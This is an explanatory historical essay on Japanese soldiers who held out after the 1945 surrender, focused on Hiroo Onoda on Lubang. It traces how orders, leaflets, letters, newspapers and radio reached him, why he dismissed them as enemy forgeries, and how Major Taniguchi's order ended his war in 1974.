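# Human holdouts who disbelieved news that the world had changed

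## Who were the holdouts, and how were they told that the war was over?

A holdout is a person who keeps acting as if an earlier state of the world still held, even though he has been told, or could have learned, that it ended. The best-known holdouts are Japanese soldiers who stayed in the jungles of Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands after Japan surrendered in 1945. The last confirmed one came out in December 1974. Other holdouts include a Spanish garrison in the Philippines that refused to accept that the Spanish–American War was over, and some Japanese emigrants in Brazil who still believed after August 1945 that Japan had won.

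Almost everything the holdouts could learn about the outside world came from testimony, meaning what other people said, wrote or broadcast. A soldier on a Philippine mountain could not see the surrender in Tokyo Bay. He had a voice on a radio or a leaflet dropped from an aeroplane, and he had to authenticate it, which means checking that it really came from its named sender.

### From the broadcast to the signature

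Japan's war ended in stages over more than two weeks. On 10 August 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan's government offered to accept the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied ultimatum of 26 July, provided the emperor kept his prerogatives. At noon on 15 August, Japanese radio played a recording of Emperor Hirohito reading out the decision. President Truman announced the capitulation the same day and suspended offensive operations. Hirohito did not order his forces to cease fire until four in the afternoon of 16 August. A Japanese delegation flew to Manila on 19 August to collect the Allied requirements, American troops began landing near Tokyo on 28 August, and the two sides signed the surrender aboard the battleship *Missouri* on 2 September.

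Hirohito's broadcast was weak evidence of surrender for anyone not already expecting it. David Powers notes in *Japan: No Surrender in World War Two* that the emperor had never addressed the public by radio before and did not explicitly mention surrender or defeat. Hardly any listener, then, could have recognised his voice. He said that the government had accepted the Allies' "Joint Declaration", which meant little to a soldier who had never heard of Potsdam. WW2 Days' *Hirohito Decides Fate of His Nation*, a popular history, adds that the sound was poor and the language courtly, and that some listeners could not tell whether Japan had surrendered or the emperor was urging them to resist an invasion. Army officers in Tokyo did understand what was planned, and a group of them tried to seize the palace and destroy the recording the night before the broadcast.

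The Allies also had trouble authenticating messages, though they had ways of checking them that a private in the hills of Luzon lacked. Military Review's *Surrender on the Air*, a Signal Corps history of the radio traffic, describes American operators in Manila calling Tokyo for most of 15 August while Tokyo's stations kept exchanging messages with Stockholm, Singapore and Saigon. One Tokyo operator did respond, but he began sending enciphered Japanese traffic, apparently because he mistook the American transmitter for a Japanese station in Manila. Once General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander, had a working channel, his headquarters asked Tokyo to report any unauthorised transmission on it. He also required the Japanese envoy to carry a document authenticated by the emperor. The envoy's aircraft was to be white with green crosses, and messages about the flight were to use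 the code word "Bataan".

### How the order travelled

On 16 August the Japanese government told MacArthur how long the cease-fire order would probably take. Its estimate, printed in Military Review, was 48 hours within Japan, six days for China, Manchuria, Korea and most of the southern regions, eight days for Bougainville, and twelve for the various headquarters in New Guinea and the Philippines. The government said that "whether and when" the order would reach the front line was "difficult to foresee". Delay was already clearly dangerous. At about noon that day, four hours before the order went out, Japanese aircraft had attacked Allied ships off Shikoku.

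Hirohito wanted the order to be believed as well as delivered quickly, so he sent members of his own family to the main overseas commands to vouch for it in person. The Japanese messages listed three routes: to Manchuria by way of Seoul, to Nanking by way of Shanghai, and to Saigon by way of Shanghai and Canton. Prince Takeda Tsuneyoshi, who had served at the headquarters of the Kwantung Army, went back to Manchuria to see that the army complied. Prince Kan'in Haruhito went to Saigon, the seat of the southern armies. The messages do not name either prince or the family member bound for Nanking. All three destinations were headquarters, so any assurances the princes brought still had to be passed down the chain of command.

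That chain was slow even at the top. *Delay in Japanese Surrender*, a British record, reports that Field Marshal Terauchi, in Saigon, told the Allies he had received no orders from the emperor about sending delegates. Meanwhile, MacArthur was asking Admiral Mountbatten, the British commander in the region, to go slow until the surrender had taken place. During those eighteen days, a Japanese officer who asked whether his country had formally surrendered could truthfully have been told that it had not.

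Formal authority for the surrender came from General Order No. 1. *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* gives the text, in which Japan's Imperial General Headquarters, by direction of the emperor, orders all its commanders at home and abroad to have their men cease hostilities, lay down their arms, stay where they are and surrender unconditionally. According to the Press Association's *Japanese Defeat*, a news report from Tokyo dated 2 September, MacArthur's first instruction after the ceremony was that the Japanese should radio all field commanders to surrender immediately. The men below those commanders needed a release order, which is a command from a recognised superior that ends a soldier's duty, whatever he believes about the war. A release order has to pass through every officer in between. The Japanese commander in the Cagayan Valley of northern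 Luzon, for example, promised to surrender his remaining units as soon as he had word from his own superior. If a unit's superior was dead or out of radio contact, the order could not reach the unit through him.

Most local commanders took steps to surrender as soon as they heard the emperor's proclamation by radio, according to the chapter *Japan's Surrender* in the US Army's official history. On Mindanao the officer in charge of 4,000 air force personnel opened negotiations at once, and in southern Luzon an admiral with 1,500 naval men approached a guerrilla organisation. Small groups without a radio were much harder to reach, so American commanders used leaflets scattered from aircraft, loudspeakers, signboards, and prisoners of war who volunteered to talk to their comrades. They also dropped letters addressed to particular commanders.

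Leaflets were the easiest of these to send in bulk and probably the hardest to trust. The CIA's *Information War in Pacific* explains that the Office of War Information, the American wartime propaganda agency, had used radio and leaflets to spread distrust of Japan's military leaders, lower morale and encourage surrender. Its targets included soldiers hiding on islands that the Allies had already taken. A soldier there might have spent months receiving leaflets that urged him to surrender. The leaflets sent after 15 August announced that the war was over, but they came from the same enemy and made the same request, so he could not tell from them that the news was true.

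### The teaching against surrender

The army had also taught its men that surrender was a disgrace. The Field Service Code that General Hideki Tojo issued in 1941 instructed soldiers to die rather than "live in shame as a prisoner". In 1940, the army had rewritten its regulations to require that wounded men not fall into enemy hands. In 1942, it changed its criminal code so that an officer who surrendered his men faced at least six months in prison. That penalty was mild, and disgrace was probably the heavier threat. Powers notes that the prisoners who came home from the 1904–05 war with Russia had lived as social outcasts.

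Fear also kept men from surrendering. Most Japanese servicemen had heard from their own side that the Allies would torture or kill them, and even most of those who surrendered expected to die. The fear had some basis, since Allied troops did kill men who were trying to surrender. In 1945 the Office of War Information acknowledged that Allied reluctance to take prisoners had made surrender difficult. According to Powers, the historian John Dower thinks this factor is often overlooked and that countless thousands of Japanese died because they saw no alternative.

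Despite the code and the fear, between 35,000 and 50,000 Japanese servicemen surrendered to the Allies before August 1945. On Okinawa alone, 11,250 surrendered between April and July, about 12 per cent of the defending force. Many of them were recent local conscripts who had been less indoctrinated. Still, a soldier who trusted a false leaflet risked losing his life and his family's good name, which helps explain why so many wanted better proof than a leaflet.

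### How many there were

Nobody has a reliable total for the holdouts, and the wartime figures are too coarse to produce one. At the surrender, Japanese ministries put about 3.6 million army and navy personnel and 2.9 million civilians in the territories outside the main islands. For the Philippines, American intelligence estimated 25,000 ground troops at the end of July 1945, while the Japanese figure was 151,102 soldiers, sailors and civilians. Most of that gap exists because the Americans counted only men fit to fight. Their later figure, which included the sick, stragglers and settlers, was about 133,000. By January 1947, 138,889 people had been sent home from the Philippines or were waiting to go, some 12,000 fewer than the Japanese figure. Deaths and clerical error could easily account for that difference, and a few hundred men in the hills would be too few to detect within it.

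One way to count the holdouts is to add up the men who came out. The table lists the main recorded groups with both a known place and a number. The first Lubang entry, and those for Palawan, Mindanao and Luzon in 1947, come from *Japanese Holdouts* (2015), a registry reposted on a blog, so they deserve some caution.

| When they came out | Place | Men |
|---|---|---|
| December 1945 | Saipan | about 47 |
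| January 1946 | Corregidor, Philippines | 20 |
| by April 1947 | Lubang, Philippines | 41 |
| April 1947 | Peleliu | 34 |
| April 1947 | Luzon, Philippines | 15 |
| April 1947 | Palawan, Philippines | 7 |
| January 1948 | Mindanao, Philippines | 200 |
| May 1948 | Guam | 2 |
| January 1949 | Iwo Jima | 2 |
| March 1950 | Lubang | 1 |
| June 1951 | Anatahan, Mariana Islands | 19 |
| 1953 | Tinian, Mariana Islands | 1 |
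| 1955 | Hollandia, Dutch New Guinea | 4 |
| 1955 | Luzon | 1 |
| 1956 | Morotai, Indonesia | 9 |
| 1956 | Mindoro, Philippines | 4 |
| May 1960 | Guam | 2 |
| January 1972 | Guam | 1 |
| March 1974 | Lubang | 1 |
| December 1974 | Morotai | 1 |

These rows add up to a little over 400 men, almost half of them from the group on Mindanao, whose size is given as a round figure of 200. Close to nine in ten of the men had come out by the middle of 1948. Fewer than fifty held out longer, including the three famous cases of the 1970s.

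The true number must be higher, because the table leaves out men who died in hiding or in gunfights with local police and soldiers. How much higher depends partly on who counts as a holdout. Powers writes that tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers remained in China after the surrender, caught between the Communists and the Nationalists or fighting for one of them. Most of those men presumably knew that Japan had lost and had joined another war. The latest reports of holdouts are unconfirmed. In 1980 a search party on Mindoro found what it took to be a captain's hut, but no proof that he was alive. Reports from the Solomon Islands may have been hoaxes to attract Japanese tourists, and two old men who supposedly emerged in the Philippines in 2005 disappeared before anyone could verify who they were.

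### Four conditions under one word

The label "holdout" describes what a man did. We can infer very little from it about what he believed, because at least four different conditions can produce the same behaviour.

Some holdouts may never have received the news. The twenty men on Corregidor seem to be a clear example. They were living in a tunnel, found a newspaper while collecting water, learned from it that the war was over and surrendered. Among the famous holdouts, the nearest case is perhaps Teruo Nakamura, an Amis man from Taiwan who surrendered to a search patrol on Morotai in December 1974. Even his case is doubtful, since nine other soldiers had gone home from the same island in 1956 and some word could have reached him by then.

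Other holdouts received the news but did not believe it. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, who stayed on Lubang until March 1974, thought the missions sent to persuade him were enemy tricks. He also believed he had to keep fighting until he was ordered to stop, so more than one of these conditions can apply to the same man.

A holdout could also believe the news and stay hidden out of fear. Local people found Shoichi Yokoi fishing in a river on Guam in January 1972. He admitted to the police that he had known for twenty years that the war was over. He had been too frightened to give himself up. Most evidence of the holdouts' beliefs comes from their own later accounts, and Yokoi's is easier to believe than some because it brought him no honour.

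Finally, a man could believe the news and still consider himself bound by his orders. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the remaining 40,000 or so Japanese in the mountains of northern Luzon, more than a third of them sick or wounded. On 24 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped him a letter proposing talks, and his reply reached the American lines two days later. According to *Japan's Surrender*, he said that he had received the order to cease hostilities and had passed it on, but had no authority to surrender his troops until he had formal notice of the signing in Tokyo. Yamashita did not dispute the state of the war, so more leaflets about it would have been useless. After further exchanges he agreed to meet the Americans on 2 September, the day of the signing.

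## How did Onoda's group explain away the messages it received?

General Yamashita believed that the war was over and was waiting only for the authority to act on it. Late in 1945, Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda and three other soldiers on Lubang, a small island about 75 miles southwest of Manila, received a surrender order in Yamashita's own name, but they decided that the Americans had forged it. Between 1945 and 1973 Onoda also rejected a note from the islanders, letters and photographs from home, newspapers, radio broadcasts and his brother's voice.

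Almost all the evidence for Onoda's reasons comes from Onoda himself. *Au nom du Japon* (Onoda, 1974), the French edition of his memoir *No Surrender: My Thirty-Year War*, describes his training and his theory of the war at length. Searching For Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero* introduces a later book by the memoir's ghostwriter, Tsuda Shin, who felt guilty about having helped to create a hero and came to believe that Onoda knew the war had ended. If Tsuda is right, some of the reasons Onoda gave are excuses he made up afterwards.

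### Three months at Futamata

The Japanese army set up the Nakano School in 1938 to train men for clandestine work. According to *The Japanese Army's Nakano School, 1938-45* (Mercado, 1995), it trained some 3,000 intelligence officers in seven years. In 1944, with the war going badly, the school opened a branch at Futamata that taught only guerrilla warfare. Language classes disappeared, and the course, once two years long, shrank to six months and then to three. Onoda joined the first class, of 230 officers, on 1 September 1944 and left on 30 November.

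Onoda's previous instructor had drilled him in suicidal attacks. At the Futamata school, he writes on page 47 of the French edition, the aim was to stay alive and keep up a guerrilla war for as long as possible, even where other soldiers would call that dishonourable. The instructors also said that a man could let the enemy capture him if it served his mission, because a prisoner can pass on false information. This contradicted the army's teaching on surrender. Trefalt (2003), in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975*, attributes the holdouts' long hiding to fear, shame and disbelief, alone or together. If Onoda describes the school accurately, the shame of capture should have influenced him less than it did most holdouts, and his disbelief and his orders should account for more of his time in hiding.

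Futamata also taught Onoda to think of information as a weapon. Onoda compares an army in ordinary war to a single cell, whereas secret war has many cells and uses every available scrap of information to confuse the enemy. A man with that training will ask what a leaflet's sender wants him to do before he asks whether the leaflet is true.

In November the class ran an exercise in which the students had to kidnap an enemy commander and blow up the airfield at Hamamatsu. A scout who ran into the "enemy" surrendered, planning to give them false information while pretending to be reluctant. Onoda admired how well the man had absorbed the lesson. He applied it himself before leaving for the Philippines when, he writes on page 55, he told his mother that she might hear of his death while he was still alive, and that he might well come back a few years later. So at 22 he already took it for granted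 that news about the war could be false, even when it came from his own side.

The students also expected very bad news. They knew that the United States was working on an atomic bomb and thought it might use one on Japan. After American troops reached Leyte, in the Philippines, in October 1944, people around them began to talk seriously about an invasion of the home islands. Onoda writes on page 50 that the class was still sure Japan would win, even if the enemy landed. A man who believed this could have accepted much of what happened in 1945, including the bombs and the American troops near Tokyo, without concluding that Japan had lost.

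The training cannot explain everything. Mercado presents Onoda as an extreme product of the school, which graduated more than 2,000 men in this late period. Onoda was the only operative the army assigned to Lubang. The men who stayed with him had not been through Futamata, yet one of them kept fighting for 27 years.

### Orders to wait

According to the historian Glenn Barnett, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi gave the new commandos their assignments on 26 December 1944. Onoda was to go to Lubang, wreck the airstrip and the harbour pier before the Americans could use them, and then fight as a guerrilla. Langbart, an archivist at the US National Archives, confirms in his post *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023) that Onoda's orders ruled out surrender under any circumstances.

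A general also spoke to Onoda before he left. Barnett says this was Akira Muto, chief of staff of Yamashita's Fourteenth Area Army, while other accounts say it was Onoda's division commander. The accounts agree more closely on what the general said. He forbade Onoda to take his own life and promised that the army would come back for him, saying, "It may take three years, it may take five." Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015) adds that he told Onoda to keep leading as long as he had one soldier left, even if they had to live on coconuts.

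Because of this promise, Onoda could see three years without a Japanese ship or aircraft as something a general had told him might happen. Most soldiers would have taken it as a sign that the war had gone badly. The promise also gave him no date after which he should conclude that nobody was coming, so when the five years ran out he could go on waiting.

His mission failed almost at once. Lubang is about 30 kilometres long and 10 wide. Barnett describes a garrison of 150 men under four commands, none of which answered to Onoda. Officers who outranked him would not let him carry out the demolitions. The Americans landed in February 1945, and most of the garrison died in hopeless charges or killed themselves. The survivors scattered into the mountains, where Onoda had hidden rice and rifles. By January 1946 he had three men with him: Corporal Shoichi Shimada, Private First Class Kinshichi Kozuka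 and Private Yuichi Akatsu.

Other Japanese were also hiding on Lubang, and 41 of them had come out by April 1947. They probably saw some of the same leaflets as Onoda, so a Japanese soldier on the island could have responded differently than he did.

### A note from the islanders and an order from a general

In October 1945 another group of soldiers showed Onoda's men a note that islanders had left, which read, "The war ended on August 15. Come down from the mountains!" In Damn Interesting's *The Soldier Who Wouldn't Quit* (2005), a popular retelling, one of the soldiers finds the note after they kill a cow. Onoda's men decided the note was Allied propaganda. Somebody had fired on them recently, and they reasoned that nobody would have done so if the war had ended.

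The men really had been shot at, but this was weak evidence that the war was still going on, because armed strangers who come down from the hills to kill cattle are likely to get shot at in peacetime too. They saw that gunfire fitted a continuing war, but apparently did not consider how the islanders would have treated them if the note were true.

They also kept provoking the gunfire that they took as proof the war was still on. Barnett writes that they burned the farmers' harvested rice each year, partly to warn the islanders off and partly to signal any Japanese ship. They occasionally took farmers or herdsmen prisoner and questioned them. According to Mike Dash History, Onoda and his companions killed 30 islanders and wounded 100 more over the three decades. HistoryNet says they attacked people who were going about their daily lives, when they were alone and vulnerable. Islanders, police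 and Philippine soldiers shot back.

Near the end of 1945 an aircraft dropped the leaflets with Yamashita's surrender order. This was far more serious than a note from villagers because Yamashita commanded the Fourteenth Area Army, which included Taniguchi's squadron. A genuine order from him would have meant that the war was over and that Onoda was released from his duty. The order that brought Onoda out in 1974 came from the same army's headquarters. In 1945 the men studied the text closely and rejected it. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, Onoda thought it was full of errors and that the Americans had forged it.

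The clumsy Japanese in the leaflet made a forgery only slightly more likely. Yamashita was by then a prisoner of the Americans, so any order from him could reach Lubang only with their help. A leaflet they handled might contain such errors whether or not he had agreed to it. The errors might have been stronger evidence if Japanese headquarters had still been printing and delivering its own orders.

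The group needed a way to authenticate an order to stop, but had none. MacArthur's headquarters and Tokyo had been able to agree on a code word, but nobody had given Onoda one to identify a genuine order. He could only inspect the text, and a suspicious reader can find something wrong with almost any text.

Onoda's group had rejected the islanders' note and already believed that the enemy was trying to talk it out of the mountains, so the general's leaflet looked like a second attempt at the same trick. Normally, messages from two senders as different as a villager and a general would support each other.

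### Akatsu leaves

Akatsu slipped away from the others in September 1949. He lived alone for six months and surrendered to Philippine forces in March 1950. Sometime that year the remaining three found a note in which he wrote that friendly troops had greeted him when he left the jungle.

The group had not yet received better evidence than Akatsu's reassuring message. He had lived with these men for more than four years, and he had gone to see what was out there, at some risk, and come to no harm. Yet according to Damn Interesting, the others were sure that the enemy was forcing him to work for it. This was at least possible, because a man under threat would write the same words as a free man, and Onoda had learned at Futamata that prisoners could be used to spread false stories. The three regarded Akatsu's departure as desertion and a betrayal, and they continued their raids more cautiously.

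Akatsu's departure mostly made the others harder to convince that the war was over. It removed the man most willing to doubt. Whatever he thought about the war, he had been unhappy enough to leave, and the men who stayed were the ones least inclined to. His departure also showed Shimada and Kozuka what the group would think of anyone who came to believe the war had ended.

It also made later messages less convincing to the group. Trefalt notes that families and authorities in Japan generally presumed that men like these were dead. Akatsu brought word that Onoda was alive, and from then on people in Japan could write to the men by name. But if Akatsu was in enemy hands, the enemy also knew their names and whatever they had told him about their homes and families in four years of talk. Personal details in a letter would have been strong evidence in 1946, when no enemy could easily have known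 them, but after 1950 the group could assume that the enemy had learned them from Akatsu.

### Letters, photographs and a brother's voice

Letters and photographs from the families of all three men were dropped on Lubang in February 1952. In the letters, the families told the men that the war was over and asked them to come back. The group concluded that this was another trick, even though familiar handwriting and recent photographs of relatives were harder to fake than a general's order, which anyone with a press could print.

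The explanation used for Akatsu could also apply here, since a relative might write under pressure, but it now required much larger assumptions. Onoda's family came from Wakayama, on Japan's main island. To make them write letters and pose for photographs, an enemy would have needed to control Wakayama, or at least operate there freely, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that Japan was holding its own. Forgery would not have required this, but the forgers would have needed samples of the families' handwriting and photographs of the right people. Either way, to keep believing that Japan had not lost, the men had to believe that the enemy had remarkable reach inside the country.

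Violence again confirmed their view. Fishermen shot Shimada in the leg in June 1953, and Onoda nursed him through the following months without medical supplies. He recovered but remained gloomy. On 7 May 1954 a Philippine Army unit killed him. Accounts differ on whether the soldiers were looking for the holdouts or were training on the island and ran into them by accident. Onoda and Kozuka can hardly have seen the difference, because in either case uniformed men had come into the hills and shot their comrade. The Philippine authorities were sending armed patrols into the same area where others were trying to convince the men that the war was over.

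The appeals continued for almost two more decades. Barnett lists leaflets, newspapers, letters and pictures from family and friends, and personal appeals by Onoda's brother over loudspeakers. A voice was in principle the hardest of these to fake. Almost no Japanese soldier could have recognised the emperor's voice in August 1945, but Onoda had grown up with his brothers. However, he had not heard any of them since 1944, and voices are hard to recognise over a loudspeaker in the hills. He could also have recognised the voice and still doubted that his brother was speaking freely, as he had with Akatsu. Barnett reports only that Onoda could not let himself believe that the appeals were anything but an elaborate American ruse.

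In Barnett's account, Onoda also took each new appeal as proof that the enemy was growing more desperate and that victory was near. He would therefore take more appeals as a sign of American weakness, but if the searchers sent none, he would go on waiting as his general had told him to. According to The Japan Times's introduction to a 2007 interview with him, he believed that the Japanese search parties were enemy spies.

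### Why the newspapers proved that Japan was winning

The searchers left Japanese newspapers and magazines behind, hoping that ordinary peacetime news would persuade the men where a direct appeal had failed. This was sensible, because years of sports results, advertisements and political quarrels are much harder to fake than a surrender order. But Onoda read the papers closely and concluded that the war was still going on.

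His French translator, Sébastien Raizer, quotes the argument on page 9 of the preface. Onoda asks who said that Japan had lost, and answers that the newspapers proved it false: "If we had lost, all the Japanese would be dead." There would be no Japan, he adds, let alone Japanese newspapers. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. If Japan had lost, it would have fought to the last person, and no Japanese would be left alive.
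2. The newspapers show that many Japanese are alive and publishing.
3. Therefore Japan has not lost.

The logic is valid and the second step was true, but the first step was wrong. Onoda had not invented it. In chapter 8 of the memoir he recalls the slogans of his youth, among them "A hundred million dead for Japan". The government, as Mercado describes it, was exhorting the entire population to fight to the death, and late in the war the army was training Nakano graduates to lead civilians in a last guerrilla campaign at home. When Onoda left in December 1944, he had a fair idea of what Japan's leaders said they would do. Because they then surrendered without the final battle, his premise was a failed forecast, which he treated as a fact about the Japanese.

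He also held a stronger form of the belief, writing that Japan would never surrender while a single Japanese remained alive, so any survivor was proof that it had not. Taken literally, this meant a Japanese soldier could reject every message about the surrender, because his own survival was enough to refute it.

Onoda formed his picture of the postwar world from these papers. According to Raizer's summary, he believed that Japan had installed Mao Zedong at the head of China in order to form an East Asian league. He also believed that Japanese strategic command was sending him messages through the publications, and he tried to decipher them. He saw leaflets, magazines and broadcasts as part of the secret war. He could therefore attribute a report that contradicted him to the enemy and an encouraging one in the same newspaper to Tokyo, and he had only his own theory for telling them apart.

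Much of what Onoda believed about the world was correct. Mao ruled China, Japan was prosperous, and the Americans, as he learned later, were having serious trouble in Vietnam. Barnett writes that Onoda took both Japan's prosperity and the American trouble in Vietnam as further proof that the war was going well for Japan. True reports from outside therefore did not weaken his theory, because he had already ruled out the surrender, the one fact that would have made sense of them, and he interpreted them without it.

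### A radio with no mistakes in it

Around 1958, by Barnett's dating, the two remaining men stole a transistor radio and batteries from a farm shack. The radio should have been better evidence than any leaflet, because nobody had planted it for them and its news and talk were meant for millions of other people. They also chose when to listen, and the broadcasts included no appeals for them to surrender.

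On page 10, Raizer reproduces a conversation in which Kozuka says the Americans are very good at faking the broadcasts. Onoda agrees and expresses his admiration. He says they must take out whatever they don't want people to hear, then send out the rest almost live. He adds that they must have hired a very gifted team, because one small mistake would reveal the deception.

Onoda had described a fair test of whether the radio broadcasts were forged. A forger who edits hours of radio every day will eventually make a mistake, so years of listening without catching one should have counted as evidence against forgery. Onoda instead concluded that the forger was skilled. Earlier, he had judged Yamashita's leaflet a forgery because it contained errors. Since he now took messages to be fake whether or not they contained mistakes, no message could have convinced him.

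Onoda came to believe this over more than a decade, in fairly small steps. In October 1945 he had to suppose only that someone had written a dishonest note. To dismiss the Yamashita leaflet, he had to believe that the enemy forged military orders, and to explain Akatsu, that it could turn a captured man. Forging the letters required knowledge of the men's families, which Akatsu could have supplied. An enemy who had already done all this could plausibly run a fake radio service, too. If the radio had come first, in the autumn of 1945, even Onoda would probably have found it far-fetched that a secret team was editing Japanese broadcasts for four men on a small island.

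The same idea also let Onoda discount the agreement among his sources. Villagers, a general, a former comrade, three families, the Japanese press and foreign radio had all reported that the war was over, which was overwhelming evidence if they were independent of one another. Onoda believed one enemy was behind all of them, so he gave their many messages no more weight than a single one.

### Two men agreeing

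From Shimada's death in May 1954 until October 1972, Kozuka was the only person Onoda could talk to freely about any of this. *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), on the Philippine news site INQUIRER.net, summarises Onoda's memoir as an account of how he convinced himself and his fellow soldiers that the war was not over. By that description, the theory was largely Onoda's and the others accepted it.

Discussing a belief with someone else helps catch mistakes if the other person knows something different or is free to object. Kozuka read the same newspapers and listened to the same radio as Onoda. He was a private first class, and Onoda was a lieutenant with orders to go on leading him as long as he lived. Kozuka had also seen how the group judged Akatsu. His agreement therefore added almost no evidence, although it must have felt like confirmation to Onoda. In their conversation about the radio, Kozuka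 assumes from the start that the broadcasts are false, Onoda supplies details of how they might be faked, and neither raises the possibility that they are real.

The two also had a lot to lose by being wrong. Shimada had died for the mission, and they had killed islanders for it. Onoda writes that when he finally accepted the defeat, he asked himself what Shimada and Kozuka had died for. He still spoke about the island with some tenderness in 2007, when he recalled defending it with his two comrades and told The Japan Times that "some dreams are best not to wake up from". Neither man may have wanted to be the one to ask whether they were wrong, but this is a guess, and Kozuka left no account of his own.

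On 19 October 1972 police caught the pair burning rice and shot Kozuka dead. Japan had declared Onoda dead in 1959, but now concluded that he was probably alive. A photograph published by HistoryNet shows Kozuka's brother on Lubang four days after the shooting, calling to Onoda to surrender and come home. The brother had no obvious reason to deceive the man who had fought beside Kozuka. Onoda evaded all the search parties that followed and held out alone for another sixteen months, until a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found him in February 1974. Kozuka's company therefore cannot have been the only thing that sustained Onoda's belief.

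## What ended Onoda's war in 1974, and had he really not known?

A few months after Kozuka's death, Onoda began to doubt that the war was still going on, well before anyone persuaded him to leave the hills. Between October 1972 and April 1973, Japan sent more than a hundred people to Lubang in three search expeditions, at a cost of about 90 million yen. Nagai Hitoshi (永井) reports in *残留日本兵とメディア*, a study of Japanese press coverage of the case, that Onoda heard his elder brother Tadao calling and was sure the voice was Tadao's. But he stayed hidden because he suspected that the search had some other purpose, could see armed Filipino soldiers escorting the Japanese searchers, and was furious about Kozuka's death.

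After the searchers had gone, he studied the newspapers they had left. He had also noticed that the Philippine authorities treated Kozuka's body with respect, and that Japanese and Filipinos seemed on friendly terms. He still suspected propaganda, but according to Nagai he started to think the war might be over. The *Asahi Shimbun*, a Tokyo daily, later reported him as saying that he had first thought of going home in about March 1973.

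### A camper at Wakayama Point

Norio Suzuki was 24, had dropped out of college and had spent several years wandering across Asia. News stories after Kozuka's death gave him the idea of looking for Onoda, then a panda, then the Abominable Snowman. He reached Lubang on 9 February 1974 and a week later camped alone by a river at Wakayama Point. Onoda watched him from the first day, because he might be a Philippine airman or have companions nearby. Shortly before sunset on 20 February, Onoda walked up to him with his rifle levelled, prepared to shoot.

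Mike Dash History quotes a passage of Onoda's memoir in which he says he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick woollen socks with rubber sandals. Onoda reasoned that no islander would dress like that, because anyone on Lubang who could afford socks would also have shoes. Suzuki saluted twice with trembling hands, and his polite Japanese convinced Onoda that he had grown up in Japan. An enemy setting a trap would probably not have chosen such a man. Onoda had also spent four days checking that Suzuki was alone, so it was fairly safe to listen.

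Onoda seems to have learned more from the islanders than from anything Suzuki said. He told Urabe Toshio, the Japanese ambassador in Manila, that he had approached the camp thinking the war was about 99 per cent certain to be over if the local people let a Japanese man camp alone. He thought he would have to gamble on the last one per cent, and if he lost, he could blame only his own poor judgement.

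Everything Onoda had rejected until then, including the leaflets and letters from home, had come from people who wanted him to believe something. The islanders left Suzuki in peace without meaning to tell Onoda anything, and he knew from long experience how they reacted to Japanese soldiers in the hills.

Suzuki told Onoda that the war was over and asked him to come back to Japan. Onoda was angry that a stranger expected one sentence to persuade him after all those years. "No, I won't go back! For me, the war hasn't ended!" he replied. He could have said this even if he accepted that everyone else had stopped fighting. According to TIME's *Hiroo Worship*, a news report from March 1974, he would surrender only if his commanding officer rescinded his orders in person. He let Suzuki photograph him, and the next morning he said he would come out at any time if such an order came.

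### The order of 9 March

The Japanese government sent Yoshimi Taniguchi, the major who had given Onoda his assignment in December 1944. Taniguchi was now 63 and sold books in Kyushu. The Philippine air force closed the island to reporters, and from 5 March Taniguchi and Suzuki camped at Wakayama Point. They left messages for Onoda in the hills and waited.

Onoda describes what followed in the first chapter of his memoir. On 9 March he covered himself with branches and leaves, crossed the river, and watched a yellow tent with a Japanese flag above it from a nearby hill. He still feared a trap. He had chosen to arrive at dusk because there would be just enough light to make sure that the man was Taniguchi, and enough darkness to escape if he was not. When he walked into the open, he recognised the major's voice from inside the tent. Taniguchi asked him to wait while he changed his clothes,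 then came out in an army cap and gave him cigarettes stamped with the imperial chrysanthemum. Holding the paper in both hands, he read out an order headed 19 September, which TIME dates to 1945. It had three clauses:

1. In accordance with the imperial command, the Fourteenth Area Army has ceased all combat.
2. Under headquarters command A-2003, the Special Squadron is relieved of all military duties.
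3. The squadron's units and soldiers must stop fighting at once and place themselves under the nearest superior officer. If they cannot reach one, they must contact the American or Philippine forces and follow their instructions.

Taniguchi said that was all. Onoda waited, certain that the major would come closer and whisper to him. InsideHook's *The Japanese Soldier Who Fought WWII for 30 Years Too Long* (2018) quotes the English translation of what he expected to hear: "I will tell you your real orders later." He assumed Taniguchi was delaying because he could not speak freely in front of Suzuki, a civilian. But the major barely glanced at him and slowly folded the document. Onoda writes that he realised only then that there was no hidden message and that everything he had just heard was true. He was appalled that Japan had lost, felt foolish for having been so wary on the way there, and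 emptied the magazine of his rifle.

Onoda had once taken the absence of mistakes in radio broadcasts as proof that the forgers were skilled. This time he had predicted that Taniguchi would do something specific within a minute or so, and when Taniguchi did not, Onoda counted that against his theory. Taniguchi had many more chances to do it that night. Suzuki drank a lot of sake and fell asleep, while Onoda reported on his thirty years of operations until dawn. Taniguchi listened, nodded and repeatedly told him to get some sleep.

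### News, or permission to stop

Taniguchi's reading could have ended Onoda's war by informing him that the fighting had stopped, or by releasing him from his duty to continue. The text contained little information. Its third clause implies that Japan had lost, because an undefeated army does not tell its men to take instructions from the enemy, but the text does not state this directly. Onoda had also received much the same news in late 1945, in the leaflet carrying General Yamashita's surrender order. In 1974 he could authenticate the order for the first time, because he knew Taniguchi's face and voice.

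The sequence of events also suggests that release mattered more. The condition Onoda named on 20 February was about orders, and he did not ask Suzuki for proof that the war was over. He also seems to have known what the order said before Taniguchi read it. Nagai writes that Onoda approached the tent after checking both Suzuki's message and a written order from Taniguchi. According to the *Asahi*'s headlines of 11 March, he decided on the evening of 8 March to come down, after finding a copy of the order in a message box on a hill. One headline adds that his responsibility as an officer had ended. The memoir's opening chapter mentions only the message from Suzuki, which makes Taniguchi's reading more dramatic than it probably was.

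Still, he may have learned something from the reading. He had told the ambassador he was almost certain the war was over, but that didn't mean he believed Japan had lost. He had concluded from newspapers that Japan was prosperous and had powerful allies, so he could easily have thought the war had ended on favourable terms. He could have walked into the camp expecting peace and still have been shocked by defeat. If he also expected secret orders, as he says, he cannot have been entirely sure that the war was over.

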